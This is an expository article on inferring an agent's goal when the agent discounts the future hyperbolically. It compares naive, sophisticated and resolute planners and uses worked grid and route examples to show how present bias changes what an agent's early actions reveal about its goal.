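# Inferring the goal of a present-biased agent that discounts hyperbolically

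## Goal recognition and two ways of discounting the future

Goal recognition is the task of inferring which of several candidate goals an agent is pursuing, from only some of its actions and before it reaches the goal. The agent may be a person, a robot or a program, and the observer may be a person or a program. The task comes up in intrusion detection, smart homes for disabled residents, computer games and work that people share with robots.

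Most goal recognition methods assume that the agent discounts future reward exponentially, meaning that each further step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Such an agent keeps to its plan unless it learns something new. People often abandon plans without learning anything new, as when they join a gym and then stay at home. With hyperbolic discounting, value falls steeply over the first steps of delay and slowly after that, which describes such reversals. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting will interpret the same actions differently.

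### Planning in reverse

Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, begin with a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may have posted a letter and be heading to her next errand, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may just be behaving oddly. Onlookers settle on an explanation in a moment. Baker and colleagues propose that they do so by running a model of planning backwards, considering what she would do for each possible goal and favouring the goal whose plan best matches what she did.

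The standard recipe in computer science works the same way. The observer assumes some way in which the agent plans, predicts its actions under each candidate goal, and compares the predictions with the actions it took. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, do the comparison with Bayes' rule. For a goal G and observed actions O,

P(G | O) ∝ P(O | G) · P(G),

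where P(G) is the probability that the observer gave the goal beforehand. To get P(O | G), they ask a planning program for two routes to G, the cheapest one that includes the observed actions and the cheapest one that does not. If the first costs Δ more than the second, the odds that an agent seeking G would act as observed are exp(−αΔ), with α a positive constant. Actions that take an agent out of its way to G therefore count against G, and the longer the detour, the more they count.

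Their example has an agent on an 11-by-11 grid with six possible goals, where a straight move costs 1 and a diagonal move costs √2. After the agent has made six moves, the cheapest route to goal A costs 7 + 3√2 (about 11.2) if it includes those moves and 1 + 5√2 (about 8.1) if it does not, so an agent heading for A would have added about 3.2 to its cost. For goal C the added cost is only 0.8. With α = 1 and equal prior probabilities, C is about 7.5 times as probable as A. The agent actually ends at goal E, by a route that is not the shortest to any of the goals. An earlier version of the method, which accepted only lowest-cost plans, would have ruled out all six goals.

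Goal recognition depends on how the observer assumes the agent plans. Masters and Vered (2021), in *What's the Context?*, list twenty assumptions common in work on goal recognition, often left unstated. By default, this work assumes that the agent is rational, shares the observer's model of the world and pursues a single, unchanging goal. *GRAIL* (2026), which introduces a method for learning from demonstrations how agents pursue each goal, finds that methods built on planning and those built on reinforcement learning both assume the agent behaves as the planner or learner would.

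### Rewards, policies and softmax choice

Reinforcement learning has terms for stating such assumptions exactly. At each step the agent is in a state, such as a square on a grid, and picks an action, such as a move to the next square. The action leads to a new state and brings a reward, which may be negative. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its plan.

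A perfect planner always takes the action with the highest value. Observers usually assume something looser, softmax choice:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(α · Q(s, a)).

With α = 0 the agent acts at random, and as α grows it comes closer to always choosing the action with the highest value. Suppose two actions have values of 10 and 8. The agent picks the better one 88% of the time at α = 1, but only 55% of the time at α = 0.1. Mistakes that lose little value are common under this rule and those that lose a lot are rare, so a single odd step makes a goal less probable without eliminating it.

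Softmax choice treats departures from the best plan as unrelated slips, but *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) argues that human departures are more systematic. Its example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who assumes that departures are random will soon conclude, from how often this person smokes, that they want to smoke.

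So far the candidate goals have formed a short list. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a whole reward function, which specifies how much the agent values each place it might reach and how much it minds each step on the way. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the problem as recovering a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Keren and Yeoh (2019), in *Goal Recognition Design*, say that goal recognition is to planning what inverse reinforcement learning is to reinforcement learning. Economists estimate much the same thing in dynamic discrete choice models. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the two traditions share one structural model, centred on softmax choice. A reward function carries more information than a goal label, but it is harder to determine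 because many reward functions can produce the same behaviour.

### Counting how long a goal stays hidden

Some environments give a goal away at once and others hide it almost to the end. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019), in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, measure this with worst-case distinctiveness, or wcd: the largest number of actions that an agent can take before its goal is revealed. Lower is better for the observer. (They count costs, which comes to the same thing when every action costs 1.)

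Keren and Yeoh's tutorial includes a grid where one can do the count by hand. The agent starts at S, moves up, down, left or right, and takes a shortest route to one of two goals.

```
G1  .   .   .   G2
.   .   .   .   .
.   .   .   .   .
.   .   .   .   .
.   .   S   .   .
```

Each goal is six moves away: four up, and two to the left for G1 or to the right for G2. The agent may make these moves in any order. A first move to the left reveals that the goal is G1, because no shortest route to G2 begins that way. Upward moves fit both goals, and the agent can make four of them before it has to turn, so the wcd is 4. A barrier directly above S would force the agent to turn on its first move, reducing the wcd to 0 while keeping both routes at six moves. Goal recognition design is the practice of changing an environment in this way so that goals show sooner.

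The wcd also depends on the agent. If the agent may waste up to two moves, as Keren and colleagues allow in a similar layout, the wcd rises to 6. The agent can go up four squares, step right and step back again. After these six moves, both goals are two moves away and still within its allowance. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, accordingly define wcd for an environment paired with a model of behaviour. They work out the path that the modelled agent would take to each goal and count the opening actions that all the paths share. Their models include an agent that discounts hyperbolically.

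### How the weight of a reward falls with delay

A discount function gives the weight d(t) that an agent puts on a reward t steps away. The agent prefers the plan with the largest weighted sum of future rewards. Exponential discounting has one parameter, γ, between 0 and 1. Hyperbolic discounting also has one, k, and a larger k means more impatience. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting keeps the exponential curve but multiplies every delayed reward by a further factor β, below 1. The exponential and quasi-hyperbolic parameters in the table come from the textbook chapter *Present bias*.

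| Discounting | Weight at delay t | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 8 | Weight at t = 31 divided by weight at t = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | γ^t | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1/(1 + kt) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.75, δ = 0.9 | βδ^t (1 at t = 0) | 1 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.90 |

The last column matters most. For the exponential discounter, waiting one more day reduces a reward's value by a tenth, no matter when the wait starts. For the hyperbolic discounter, it reduces the value by half if the wait starts now, and by about 3% if it starts in a month. The quasi-hyperbolic discounter applies an extra discount to the first day only. Economists call the extra weight on what happens now present bias. The psychologist George Ainslie made the hyperbolic curve central to the study of temptation, and David Laibson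 brought the quasi-hyperbolic form into mainstream economics. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin distinguished agents who foresee their own preference reversals from agents who do not.

Evans and colleagues illustrate a preference reversal with two sums of money and the weight 1/(1 + d), where d is the delay in days. If the agent can have 100 dollars today or 110 dollars tomorrow, the 100 dollars count in full and the 110 count as 110/2 = 55, so it takes the 100. If both payments come thirty days later, the 100 dollars count as 100/31 ≈ 3.23 and the 110 as 110/32 ≈ 3.44, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger sum. This preference lasts three weeks, until the smaller payment is nine days away and the two are worth the same (100/10 = 110/11 = 10). From the next day, the agent prefers the 100 dollars.

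An exponential discounter compares 100 with 110γ at every distance, so its preference never changes. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter reverses its preference only if βδ is below 100/110, about 0.91, and δ is above it. With δ = 0.99 and β = 0.75 it does reverse, but only on the day the 100 dollars become available. With the δ of 0.9 from the table, it would take the 100 dollars at any distance. Present bias therefore makes reversals possible without making every choice unstable, and the two present-biased forms can differ in when the reversal happens.

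Hyperbolic discounting can also make an agent abandon a plan halfway through. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes an agent that can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (+30), or else go home for 0. If a reward t steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + t), the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so the agent buys the membership. One step later, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent goes home, even though it has learned nothing new.

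Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that if the weight d(t) of a reward depends only on its delay t, an agent's preferences are sure to stay consistent over time exactly when the discounting is exponential. A choice between a reward at delay t and another at delay t + 1 depends on the ratio d(t + 1)/d(t), and t shrinks as time passes. To guarantee that no such choice ever changes, the ratio must equal the same constant γ at every t, which gives d(t) = γ^t.

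Strotz's result requires that the weights depend only on delay. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let the discount function change as the agent ages, and prove that the agent is consistent if and only if its weights at each later time are proportional to its original weights for the same dates. For example, an agent that cares equally about everything up to a fixed date, and about nothing afterwards, never reverses a plan, although its weights are not exponential. If the weights depend only on delay, their theorem reduces to Strotz's result.

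### Three things that "the goal" can mean

When an agent's plans can change, its "goal" can mean three things. The aimed-for goal is the one its current plan leads to. The reached goal is the one it ends up at. The underlying preference is its ranking of the outcomes before any discounting.

Evans and colleagues describe an agent, Alice, who sets off on the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe. The path passes a doughnut shop, and when she gets close to it, she goes in. Her underlying preference is for the cafe throughout. Her aimed-for goal is the cafe for most of the walk and the doughnut shop at the end, and her reached goal is the doughnut shop. An observer who infers after three steps that her goal is the cafe is right about her plan and her preference but wrong about where she will eat. If the observer waits until she sits down, the destination is clear, but the observer may well infer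 the wrong preference from it.

This problem is much smaller with an exponential discounter. If the agent is well informed and makes no mistakes, and chance does not interfere, it reaches the goal it first aimed for. That goal is also the one it would prefer if delay didn't matter, unless discounting reverses the ranking. For example, at γ = 0.8, the agent chooses a reward of 8 one step away (worth 6.4) over a reward of 10 three steps away (worth 5.1). But an observer who knows γ can correct for distance once, at the start, and the correction holds for the whole journey.

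Baker and colleagues tested a model in which goals change. Sixteen people watched partial paths of a moving figure and rated which of three goals it was heading for. The highest correlation with their ratings was 0.83 for a model with one fixed goal, 0.94 for a model with subgoals, and 0.98 for a model in which the agent may switch goals at any step. People evidently expect others to change course. In the switching model, however, goals change at random, with the same probability at every step. A hyperbolic discounter changes course when something tempting comes close enough, and an observer who knows k and the layout of the streets can work out where this will happen.

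## How a hyperbolic discounter chooses its route

The value of a first step usually depends on what the agent expects to do later, which the discount function doesn't specify. Someone deciding whether to buy a gym membership, for example, has to predict whether they will go. A hyperbolic discounter's preferences change as time passes, so it can be right or wrong about its later choices. Two agents with the same rewards and the same k can therefore set off in different directions if they predict their later choices differently.

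### Resolute, naive and sophisticated agents

Skalse and Abate define three policies for an agent whose preferences may change. Under a resolute policy, the agent chooses the plan with the highest value as calculated from the start and follows it to the end, even if it comes to prefer another. Under a naive policy, the agent chooses the plan that looks best from its current state and takes the first action, assuming it will carry out the rest. At the next step it plans again and may do something else. Under a sophisticated policy, the agent takes the best action given what it will actually do afterwards.

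The three agents behave differently in the gym example, where the full plan looks worthwhile at the outset but not one step later. The resolute agent buys the membership and exercises. The naive agent buys it and goes home. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home after buying the membership, so it goes home without buying it.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, attribute the labels "naive" and "sophisticated" to Strotz and the economist Robert Pollak. Economists often picture a present-biased agent as a series of selves, one per period, that each make one decision and hand over to the next. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, use this picture to point out that the naive self and the sophisticated self want the same thing, since both put extra weight on what happens in their own period.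 The two differ only in what they believe about the self that takes over.

A resolute agent's choice at a given position can depend on how long it has been walking, whereas the choice of a naive or sophisticated agent depends only on the position. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a small example. At a fork, an agent with k = 1 can have a reward of 2 at once or a reward of 3 one step later. If a resolute agent starts at the fork, it compares 2 with 3/2 and takes the 2. If it starts two steps before the fork, it compares 2/3 with 3/4, decides to wait for the 3, and keeps to that decision when it arrives.

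### A counter for imagined delay

Evans and colleagues write the naive and the sophisticated agent as a single recursion. It uses a counter, d, for how many steps ahead an imagined action lies. In the notation used so far, with r(s, a) for the reward that action a brings in state s,

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(α · Q(s, a, d))

Q(s, a, d) = r(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[Q(s′, a′, d + 1)].

s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the agent imagines taking there, and E is the average over both. The first line is the softmax choice rule. The second adds the reward of the current step, discounted according to the counter d, to the value of later steps. d is 0 when the agent really acts, and each imagined step raises it by 1.

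The two agents differ in how they predict a′. The naive agent draws it from P(a′ | s′, d + 1), so it expects its later self to weigh rewards by the delays it sees now. The sophisticated agent draws it from P(a′ | s′, 0), because its later self will treat the moment of choice as the present. The sophisticated agent resets the counter to 0 only to predict the choice and still values the result at d + 1, so it can predict that its later self will make a choice it now dislikes.

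The same counter, d, can describe a resolute agent, which Evans and colleagues do not model. A resolute agent keeps increasing d from the start of the journey as it actually walks, and never resets it to 0.

Under exponential discounting, resetting the counter does not change which option is best. A reward t steps beyond a state imagined d steps ahead has weight γ^(d + t) = γ^d · γ^t. Every option in that state shares the factor γ^d, so their ranking does not depend on d. Hyperbolic weights, 1/(1 + k(d + t)), have no such common factor, so the best option can depend on d. Skalse and Abate prove the general result that, under exponential discounting, being optimal, resolute, naive and sophisticated are equivalent conditions on a policy.

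That theorem is about agents that always take a best action. In the recursion above, the agent sometimes slips, and it allows for later slips when it plans. The factor γ^d then has a small effect, because it shrinks the differences between values. A naive agent therefore expects its later choices to be noisier than they will be, even if it discounts exponentially. Skalse and Abate's softmax versions of the naive and sophisticated agents plan as if they will make no later slips, which removes the effect.

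### Two doughnut shops and a cafe

In Evans and colleagues' main example, the naive agent, Alice, sets off for the vegetarian cafe but ends up in a doughnut shop. The sophisticated agent, Beth, has similar preferences, but she foresees that she would end up in the doughnut shop too if she took Alice's route, so she takes a longer one to the cafe.

A simplified map with made-up step counts shows what each of them does and when. It has two identical doughnut shops, D1 and D2, and one cafe.

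```
start --3-- D1

start --3-- junction --1-- D2
                |
                +------4------ cafe

start ----------8---------- cafe   (long road, avoids the junction)
```

A doughnut is worth 10 and a meal at the cafe is worth 24. The agent receives the reward on arrival, and k = 1. (Evans and colleagues give each restaurant a second reward one step after arrival, but one reward is enough to distinguish the routes.) The agent only has to choose at the start and at the junction, since turning back never helps.

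| Option | Value seen from the start | Value seen from the junction |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 10/4 = 2.50 | – |
| D2, through the junction | 10/5 = 2.00 | 10/2 = 5.00 |
| Cafe, through the junction | 24/8 = 3.00 | 24/5 = 4.80 |
| Cafe, by the long road | 24/9 = 2.67 | – |

From the start, the best option is the cafe through the junction. The resolute and naive agents both choose it, and their first three steps are identical. The resolute agent walks all the way to the cafe. At the junction, the doughnut is one step away and worth 5, while the cafe is four steps away and worth 4.8, so the naive agent turns into D2.

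The sophisticated agent plans backward from the junction. It predicts that it would choose D2 there, so it rules out reaching the cafe through the junction, an outcome worth 3 from the start. Going through the junction would instead get it D2, a doughnut four steps from the start and worth 2. The long road is worth 2.67, more than D2 or D1 (2.5), so the agent takes it.

The naive agent's walk is hard to explain with any fixed set of tastes. If it wanted the cafe, it should have kept walking, and if it wanted a doughnut, it could have had one a step sooner at D1. Yet each decision seemed best to the agent when it made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls this a dynamic choice problem, in which a series of choices serves the agent's concerns badly although each choice seems well suited to them.

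An exponential discounter never ends up at D2, because D1 offers the same doughnut sooner, and it never takes the long road, because the junction road reaches the same cafe sooner. It prefers the cafe through the junction to D1 if 24γ^7 is more than 10γ^3, which requires γ to be above about 0.80. Otherwise, it goes to D1. At the junction, it continues to the cafe as long as γ is above about 0.75, so an agent that set out for the cafe will get there. Barring slips, only a present-biased agent ends up at D2 or takes the long road on this map, so an observer can treat either route as evidence of present bias.

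### How much the cafe has to be worth

With the doughnut still worth 10, the naive agent reverses only if the cafe's value, C, is between 20 and 25. It heads for the junction only if C/8 is more than 10/4, so C has to be above 20. It then gives in to the doughnut only if C/5 is less than 10/2, so C has to be below 25.

The same upper limit applies to the sophisticated agent's detour. If C is above 25, it knows it will resist the doughnut, so it has no reason to avoid the junction. If C is below 25, it compares the long road, worth C/9, with D1, worth 2.5, and takes the long road only if C is above 22.5.

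| Value of the cafe | Resolute agent | Naive agent | Sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | D1 | D1 | D1 |
| 20 to 22.5 | Cafe, through the junction | D2 | D1 |
| 22.5 to 25 | Cafe, through the junction | D2 | Cafe, by the long road |
| Above 25 | Cafe, through the junction | Cafe, through the junction | Cafe, through the junction |

Between 20 and 22.5, the sophisticated agent goes straight to D1, even though at the start it would prefer to eat at the cafe. It expects to give in to temptation at the junction, and the cafe isn't worth the longer route that avoids it. An onlooker would see only an agent going for a doughnut.

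The route also depends on the agent's impatience, k. When the cafe is worth 24, an agent at the junction prefers the doughnut if k is above 0.875, and an agent choosing between the long road and D1 prefers the long road if k is below 1.75. A sophisticated agent therefore walks through the junction if k is below 0.875, takes the long road if k is between 0.875 and 1.75, and goes to D1 if k is higher. A naive agent heads for the junction whatever its k is, because 24/(1 + 7k) is always more than 10/(1 + 3k), and it ends at D2 whenever k is above 0.875.

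These routes assume an agent that makes no mistakes, and the values of the options are close together. Under the recursion with α = 1, a naive agent at the start would pick the junction road 37% of the time, the long road 34% and D1 29%, which is only a weak preference. With α = 10, the naive agent takes the junction road 96% of the time and, once at the junction, turns into D2 88% of the time. The sophisticated agent takes the long road 84% of the time and otherwise usually goes to D1.

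### When foresight helps and when it hurts

On this map, the sophisticated agent never does worse than the naive one, but it can in other settings. Much depends on whether the agent is putting off a cost or waiting for a reward.

The textbook chapter *Sophisticated present bias* has an example of each, with quasi-hyperbolic discounting at β = 0.5 and δ = 1. In the first, the agent can pay a library fine of 10 dollars today, 15 next week or 25 the week after. The naive agent plans to pay next week, because 15 dollars next week feels like 7.50 today. But when next week comes, paying 25 dollars a week later feels like 12.50, which is less than 15, so the agent delays again and pays 25. The sophisticated agent foresees this second delay, so it compares 10 dollars today with 25 in two weeks and pays today.

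In the other example, the agent can watch one film: an acceptable one today, worth 6, a good one next week, worth 10, or a great one in two weeks, worth 16. The naive agent plans to wait for the great film, but gives in after a week and watches the good one. The sophisticated agent knows that it would give in, so it rules out the great film. The good film next week is worth only 5 to it today, so it watches the acceptable film at once and ends up with 4 less than the naive agent.

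According to *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999), naive people generally do unpleasant things too late and pleasant things too soon. Sophisticated people delay unpleasant things less, but do pleasant things even sooner.

Kleinberg and colleagues measure how much worse than optimal sophisticated and naive agents can do. They represent a task as a network of points joined by one-way steps, each with a cost, and the agent must get from start to finish. The agent weights the cost of the immediate step b times as heavily as later costs, with b above 1 (so b corresponds to 1/β), and does no other discounting. A sophisticated agent's total cost is never more than b times the minimum, but a naive agent's can grow exponentially with the size of the network. If the steps carry rewards instead of costs, the naive agent does better in the worst case: it always collects at least 1/b of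 the maximum, while a sophisticated agent may collect an exponentially small share. This can happen in a long chain of growing rewards, as in the film example, because each self knows that the next will not wait and so the agent takes the first and smallest reward.

A sophisticated agent also never starts towards a goal and gives up partway, because it knows in advance whether it will finish. However, making the goal more valuable can make such an agent less willing to start, as Kleinberg and colleagues show with an example in which b = 2. The agent's first step takes it to a midpoint at a cost of 3. From there it can go straight to the goal at a cost of 3, or it can step to a side point at no cost and then go to the goal at a cost of 5.

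- With a reward of 9 at the goal, the agent would give up at the side point, because the last step would feel like 10. So from the midpoint it would go straight on. Seen from the start, the trip costs 2 × 3 + 3 = 9, and it sets out.
- With a reward of 10, it would finish from the side point. At the midpoint it would therefore choose the free step, since 5 later feels like less than 3 now (which counts as 6). Seen from the start, the trip now costs 2 × 3 + 5 = 11, so the agent stays at home.
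- With a reward of 11, it sets out again.

The strength of the bias can have the same kind of effect. In another of their networks, a sophisticated agent takes one path with no bias, a different path with b = 2, and the first path again with b = 10. This can't happen with naive agents, because the values of b that lead to a given path always form one unbroken range. An observer who models a sophisticated agent therefore can't assume that a slightly larger reward or a slightly stronger bias moves the route in a predictable direction.

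### When the sophisticated plan is not unique

Working backwards doesn't always give one answer. Suppose the cafe is worth exactly 25. At the junction, the doughnut and the cafe are then both worth 5, and the agent may choose either. From the start, it prefers going on to the cafe, which is worth 25/8 = 3.13, to turning into D2, which is worth 2. It therefore walks through the junction if it expects to go on, but takes the long road, worth 2.78, if it expects to turn. Both plans are sophisticated, since each is the best response to the choice the agent expects to make at the junction.

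Skalse and Abate use a similar tie to prove that an environment can have several sophisticated policies with different values, and that mixing two of them may give a policy that isn't sophisticated. They get a single policy by requiring the agent to choose with equal probability among equally good actions. In the recursion of Evans and colleagues, softmax choice also gives a single policy as long as the agent can't revisit a state, because tied actions get equal probabilities.

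Loops cause a different problem. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent with k = 1 can play a round of a game, which brings a reward of 1 at once, or set off towards a reward of 100 that lies twenty-nine steps away. A round takes two steps and has a 99% chance of returning the agent to the same choice; otherwise the episode ends. If the agent expects to keep playing forever, playing is worth about 3.0 and setting off about 3.3, so it should set off now. But if it expects to set off after this round, playing the round first is worth about 4.1 in total, so it should play. No deterministic plan is consistent with what the agent foresees itself doing, so the only sophisticated policies involve choosing at random. A naive agent never sets off, because each time it faces the choice, its best plan is to play three more rounds first.

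Skalse and Abate prove that a sophisticated policy without randomness exists in any environment where every journey must end within a fixed number of steps. In other environments, the usual approach is to look for an equilibrium among the agent's successive selves, which is a policy that no self can gain by leaving for one step if all later selves follow it. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, prove that such an equilibrium exists for a wide class of problems with infinitely many states, provided that the selves may randomise. They find it by adding a small bonus for randomness, which makes each self's choice a softmax choice, and then letting the bonus shrink to zero.

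### Partial naivety

Most people who know that they give in to temptation still underestimate how often. O'Donoghue and Rabin model this as partial naivety. The agent has a true present bias β but believes that its bias in all later periods will be β̂, which lies between β and 1. The agent is sophisticated if β̂ = β and naive if β̂ = 1. They find that, in any given situation, severe procrastination requires some minimum degree of naivety. But an agent with any degree of naivety, however slight, will procrastinate severely in some situations.

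A small error in an agent's beliefs about its later selves can change its route. Suppose an agent has k = 1 but believes that its later selves will have a different value, k̂. With the cafe at 24, it expects to give in at the junction only if k̂ is above 0.875. If k̂ is 0.9, it takes the long road and reaches the cafe, but if k̂ is 0.8, it expects to resist, walks to the junction and turns into D2, just as a fully naive agent would. If the cafe is worth 24.9, the threshold rises to about 0.99, so underestimating k by about 0.01 is enough to send the agent into D2.

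Overestimating its bias harms an agent less than underestimating it. Kleinberg and colleagues model an agent that believes its bias is b′ when it is actually b. An agent that underestimates its bias can do as badly as a naive one in the worst case. If it overestimates its bias, its total cost is never more than b′ times that of the lowest-cost route.

The type an observer should expect depends on whether it is watching a person or an artificial agent. For people, Kleinberg and colleagues cite a review by the economist Stefano DellaVigna that finds several lines of evidence for partial naivety on the optimistic side. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment in which most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more of them naive, and very few were sophisticated. This is a reason not to assume sophistication by default, though one experiment can't settle the proportions.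 It also suggests that Evans and colleagues leave out a common type of person when they omit the resolute agent. The resolute type may matter even more for artificial agents, because the reinforcement learning algorithms for hyperbolic discounting that Cao and Wang review mostly compute the policy that looks best from the start. A program that follows such a policy would walk past the doughnut shop.

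## What early actions reveal, and when the form of discounting matters

In the simplest setting for goal recognition, the form of an agent's discounting makes no difference, so an observer who learns that it is hyperbolic can interpret the agent's early actions the same way as before.

### A single reward at the goal

Suppose that every move is deterministic and that the only reward is R, which the agent receives on reaching its goal. A plan that reaches the goal in n steps is worth R · d(n), where d is the discount function. If d falls with every further step of delay, plans with fewer steps are worth more, so the best plan is a shortest path. This holds for any such d, including exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting with any degree of impatience.

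The agent also has no reason to change course. After one step along a shortest path, the rest of that path is a shortest path from the new position. A naive agent that replans therefore finds nothing better than staying on course, and a sophisticated agent foresees no temptation to avoid. On the five-by-five grid described earlier, the wcd is 4 for all of these agents, and their first few steps rule out the same goals.

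A cost for each step leaves the result intact as long as every step costs the same. If the agent pays c as it makes each step, a plan of n steps is worth

V(n) = R · d(n) − c · [d(0) + d(1) + … + d(n − 1)].

A longer path delays the reward and adds a cost, so V(n) falls as n grows and the agent still prefers the shortest path. The agent also won't give up partway. It sets out only if V(n) is above 0, the value of staying put, and after one step the remaining trip is worth V(n − 1), which is more than V(n).

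Discounting affects whether the agent sets out at all. If the goal is four steps away and c = 1, an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 sets out only if the reward is above about 5.2, while a hyperbolic discounter with k = 8 needs a reward above about 40. What we can infer about the goal's value from seeing the agent leave therefore depends on how the agent discounts.

This limits what hyperbolic discounting can explain. Kasumba and colleagues had 200 people play navigation games on six-by-six grids with a start, some blocked squares and one assigned goal. A model that assumed shortest paths predicted 71% of the moves of participants set aside for testing, and a neural network trained on other participants' moves predicted 84%. Some of the shortfall may come from ties, since two moves often both lie on a shortest path. But if the participants cared only about reaching the goal, no discount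 function would have led them off the shortest paths. Kasumba and colleagues also simulate a hyperbolic agent with k = 8. On a grid with equal steps and no reward except at the goal, that agent can differ from an optimal one only in how it breaks ties.

### A side reward that hides the goal

The form of discounting starts to matter when rewards or costs fall at different times, because the agent then has to weigh a sooner outcome against a later one. This can happen in a corridor with a goal at each end.

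```
B   .   .   *   S   .   .   .   A
```

The agent starts at S and seeks a goal worth 10 to it. The star marks a side reward worth 1, which the agent can collect only once, when it reaches the star. An agent seeking B passes the star on its way. An agent seeking A can walk straight there in four steps, or step left, collect the star, turn round and reach A in six.

| Agent seeking A | Straight to A | Star first, then A | First move |
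|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 8 | 10/33 = 0.303 | 1/9 + 10/49 = 0.315 | Left |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 10 · 0.9⁴ = 6.56 | 0.9 + 10 · 0.9⁶ = 6.21 | Right |

At S, the hyperbolic agent values the star more than a third as much as the goal, while the exponential agent values it only about a seventh as much. The hyperbolic agent therefore makes the detour.

An agent that discounts exponentially reveals its goal with its first move, going right for A and left for B, so the wcd is 0. An agent that discounts hyperbolically steps left first whichever goal it seeks, so the observer can't identify the goal until the second move, and the wcd rises to 1.

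The two present-biased forms of discounting can lead to different actions here. A quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 0.75 and δ = 0.9 goes straight to A, as the exponential agent does. Both the star and the goal lie in its future, so β shrinks their values by the same factor and doesn't affect the choice. But if the agent receives the side reward at the moment it decides to step left, the detour is worth 1 + 0.75 · 5.31 = 4.99 and the straight route 0.75 · 6.56 = 4.92, so it turns left. An observer who uses the quasi-hyperbolic form therefore has to decide which rewards count as immediate.

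### A side reward that gives the goal away

The same bias can also make the goal easier to infer. On the next map, the direct routes to A and B share their first three steps. A one-way lane leads from the start past a side reward of 1, and an agent that takes it reaches A after six steps or B after twelve.

```
start --3-- fork --1-- A
             |
             +-----1-- B

start --1-- side reward --5-- A      (one-way lane)
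                 |
                 +------11--- B
```

When the hyperbolic agent seeks A, the sums are the same as in the corridor, so it takes the lane. When it seeks B, the lane is worth 1/9 + 10/97 = 0.214 and the direct route 0.303, so it stays on the direct route. Its first move therefore reveals its goal, and the wcd is 0. The exponential agent with γ = 0.9 takes the direct route in both cases, because the lane is worth less to it whether it seeks A (6.21 against 6.56) or B (3.72 against 6.56). Its goal stays hidden until the fork, three steps later, so the wcd is 3.

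This works only if the lane is one-way. Otherwise an agent seeking B could collect the side reward, walk back and still reach B after six steps, so the hyperbolic agent would turn aside whichever goal it had.

On this map, the observer also learns from the agent not taking a detour. *GRAIL* has an example of the same inference, based on habit instead of discounting. Someone leaves home for either a grocery shop to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. Two routes to the shop take equally long, but this person always takes the one that starts north, through a park. If they set off east, a recogniser that assumes optimal behaviour assigns equal probability to the shop and the workplace, while one that models the habit infers the workplace. In grid tests with similar systematic route preferences, the versions of GRAIL recognised goals almost perfectly, and a baseline that had learned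 optimal behaviour did little better than chance.

GRAIL relies on demonstrations, but an observer who knows the agent's discount function and how much it values the side reward can predict its detours on a map where nobody has yet observed it. Kasumba and colleagues leave open how different kinds of suboptimal behaviour affect the difficulty of goal recognition. Hyperbolic discounting, at least, has no uniform effect, since it makes the goal harder to recognise in the corridor and easier to recognise at the lane.

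### One detour does not show how the agent discounts

An exponential agent with γ = 0.95 makes the same detour in the corridor, so the detour doesn't show that an agent discounts hyperbolically. Collecting the star first is worth 0.95 + 7.35 = 8.30 to the exponential agent, while walking straight to A is worth only 8.15. This agent also makes the same choices as the hyperbolic agent at the lane, taking the lane to reach A but not to reach B.

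In the corridor, an exponential agent seeking A detours to the star if γ is above about 0.94 or below about 0.51, and a hyperbolic agent does so if k is below about 0.10 or above about 2.4. Very patient agents make the detour because two more steps hardly matter to them, and very impatient ones because the star is so close. From one choice, an observer can narrow down how impatient the agent is, though two separate ranges may remain possible, but can't infer the shape of the discount function.

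A preference reversal can rule out exponential discounting. Suppose the agent has to commit to one of the two routes to A five steps before it reaches S, which makes every delay five steps longer. For the hyperbolic agent with k = 8, going straight is then worth 10/73 = 0.137 and collecting the star first is worth 1/49 + 10/89 = 0.133, so it commits to going straight. If it can choose at S instead, it goes for the star. An exponential agent would rank the two routes the same way both times, so no value of γ can account for both choices if the same agent makes them without slips or new information. Other discount functions can also produce reversals, so the two choices don't prove that the discounting is hyperbolic.

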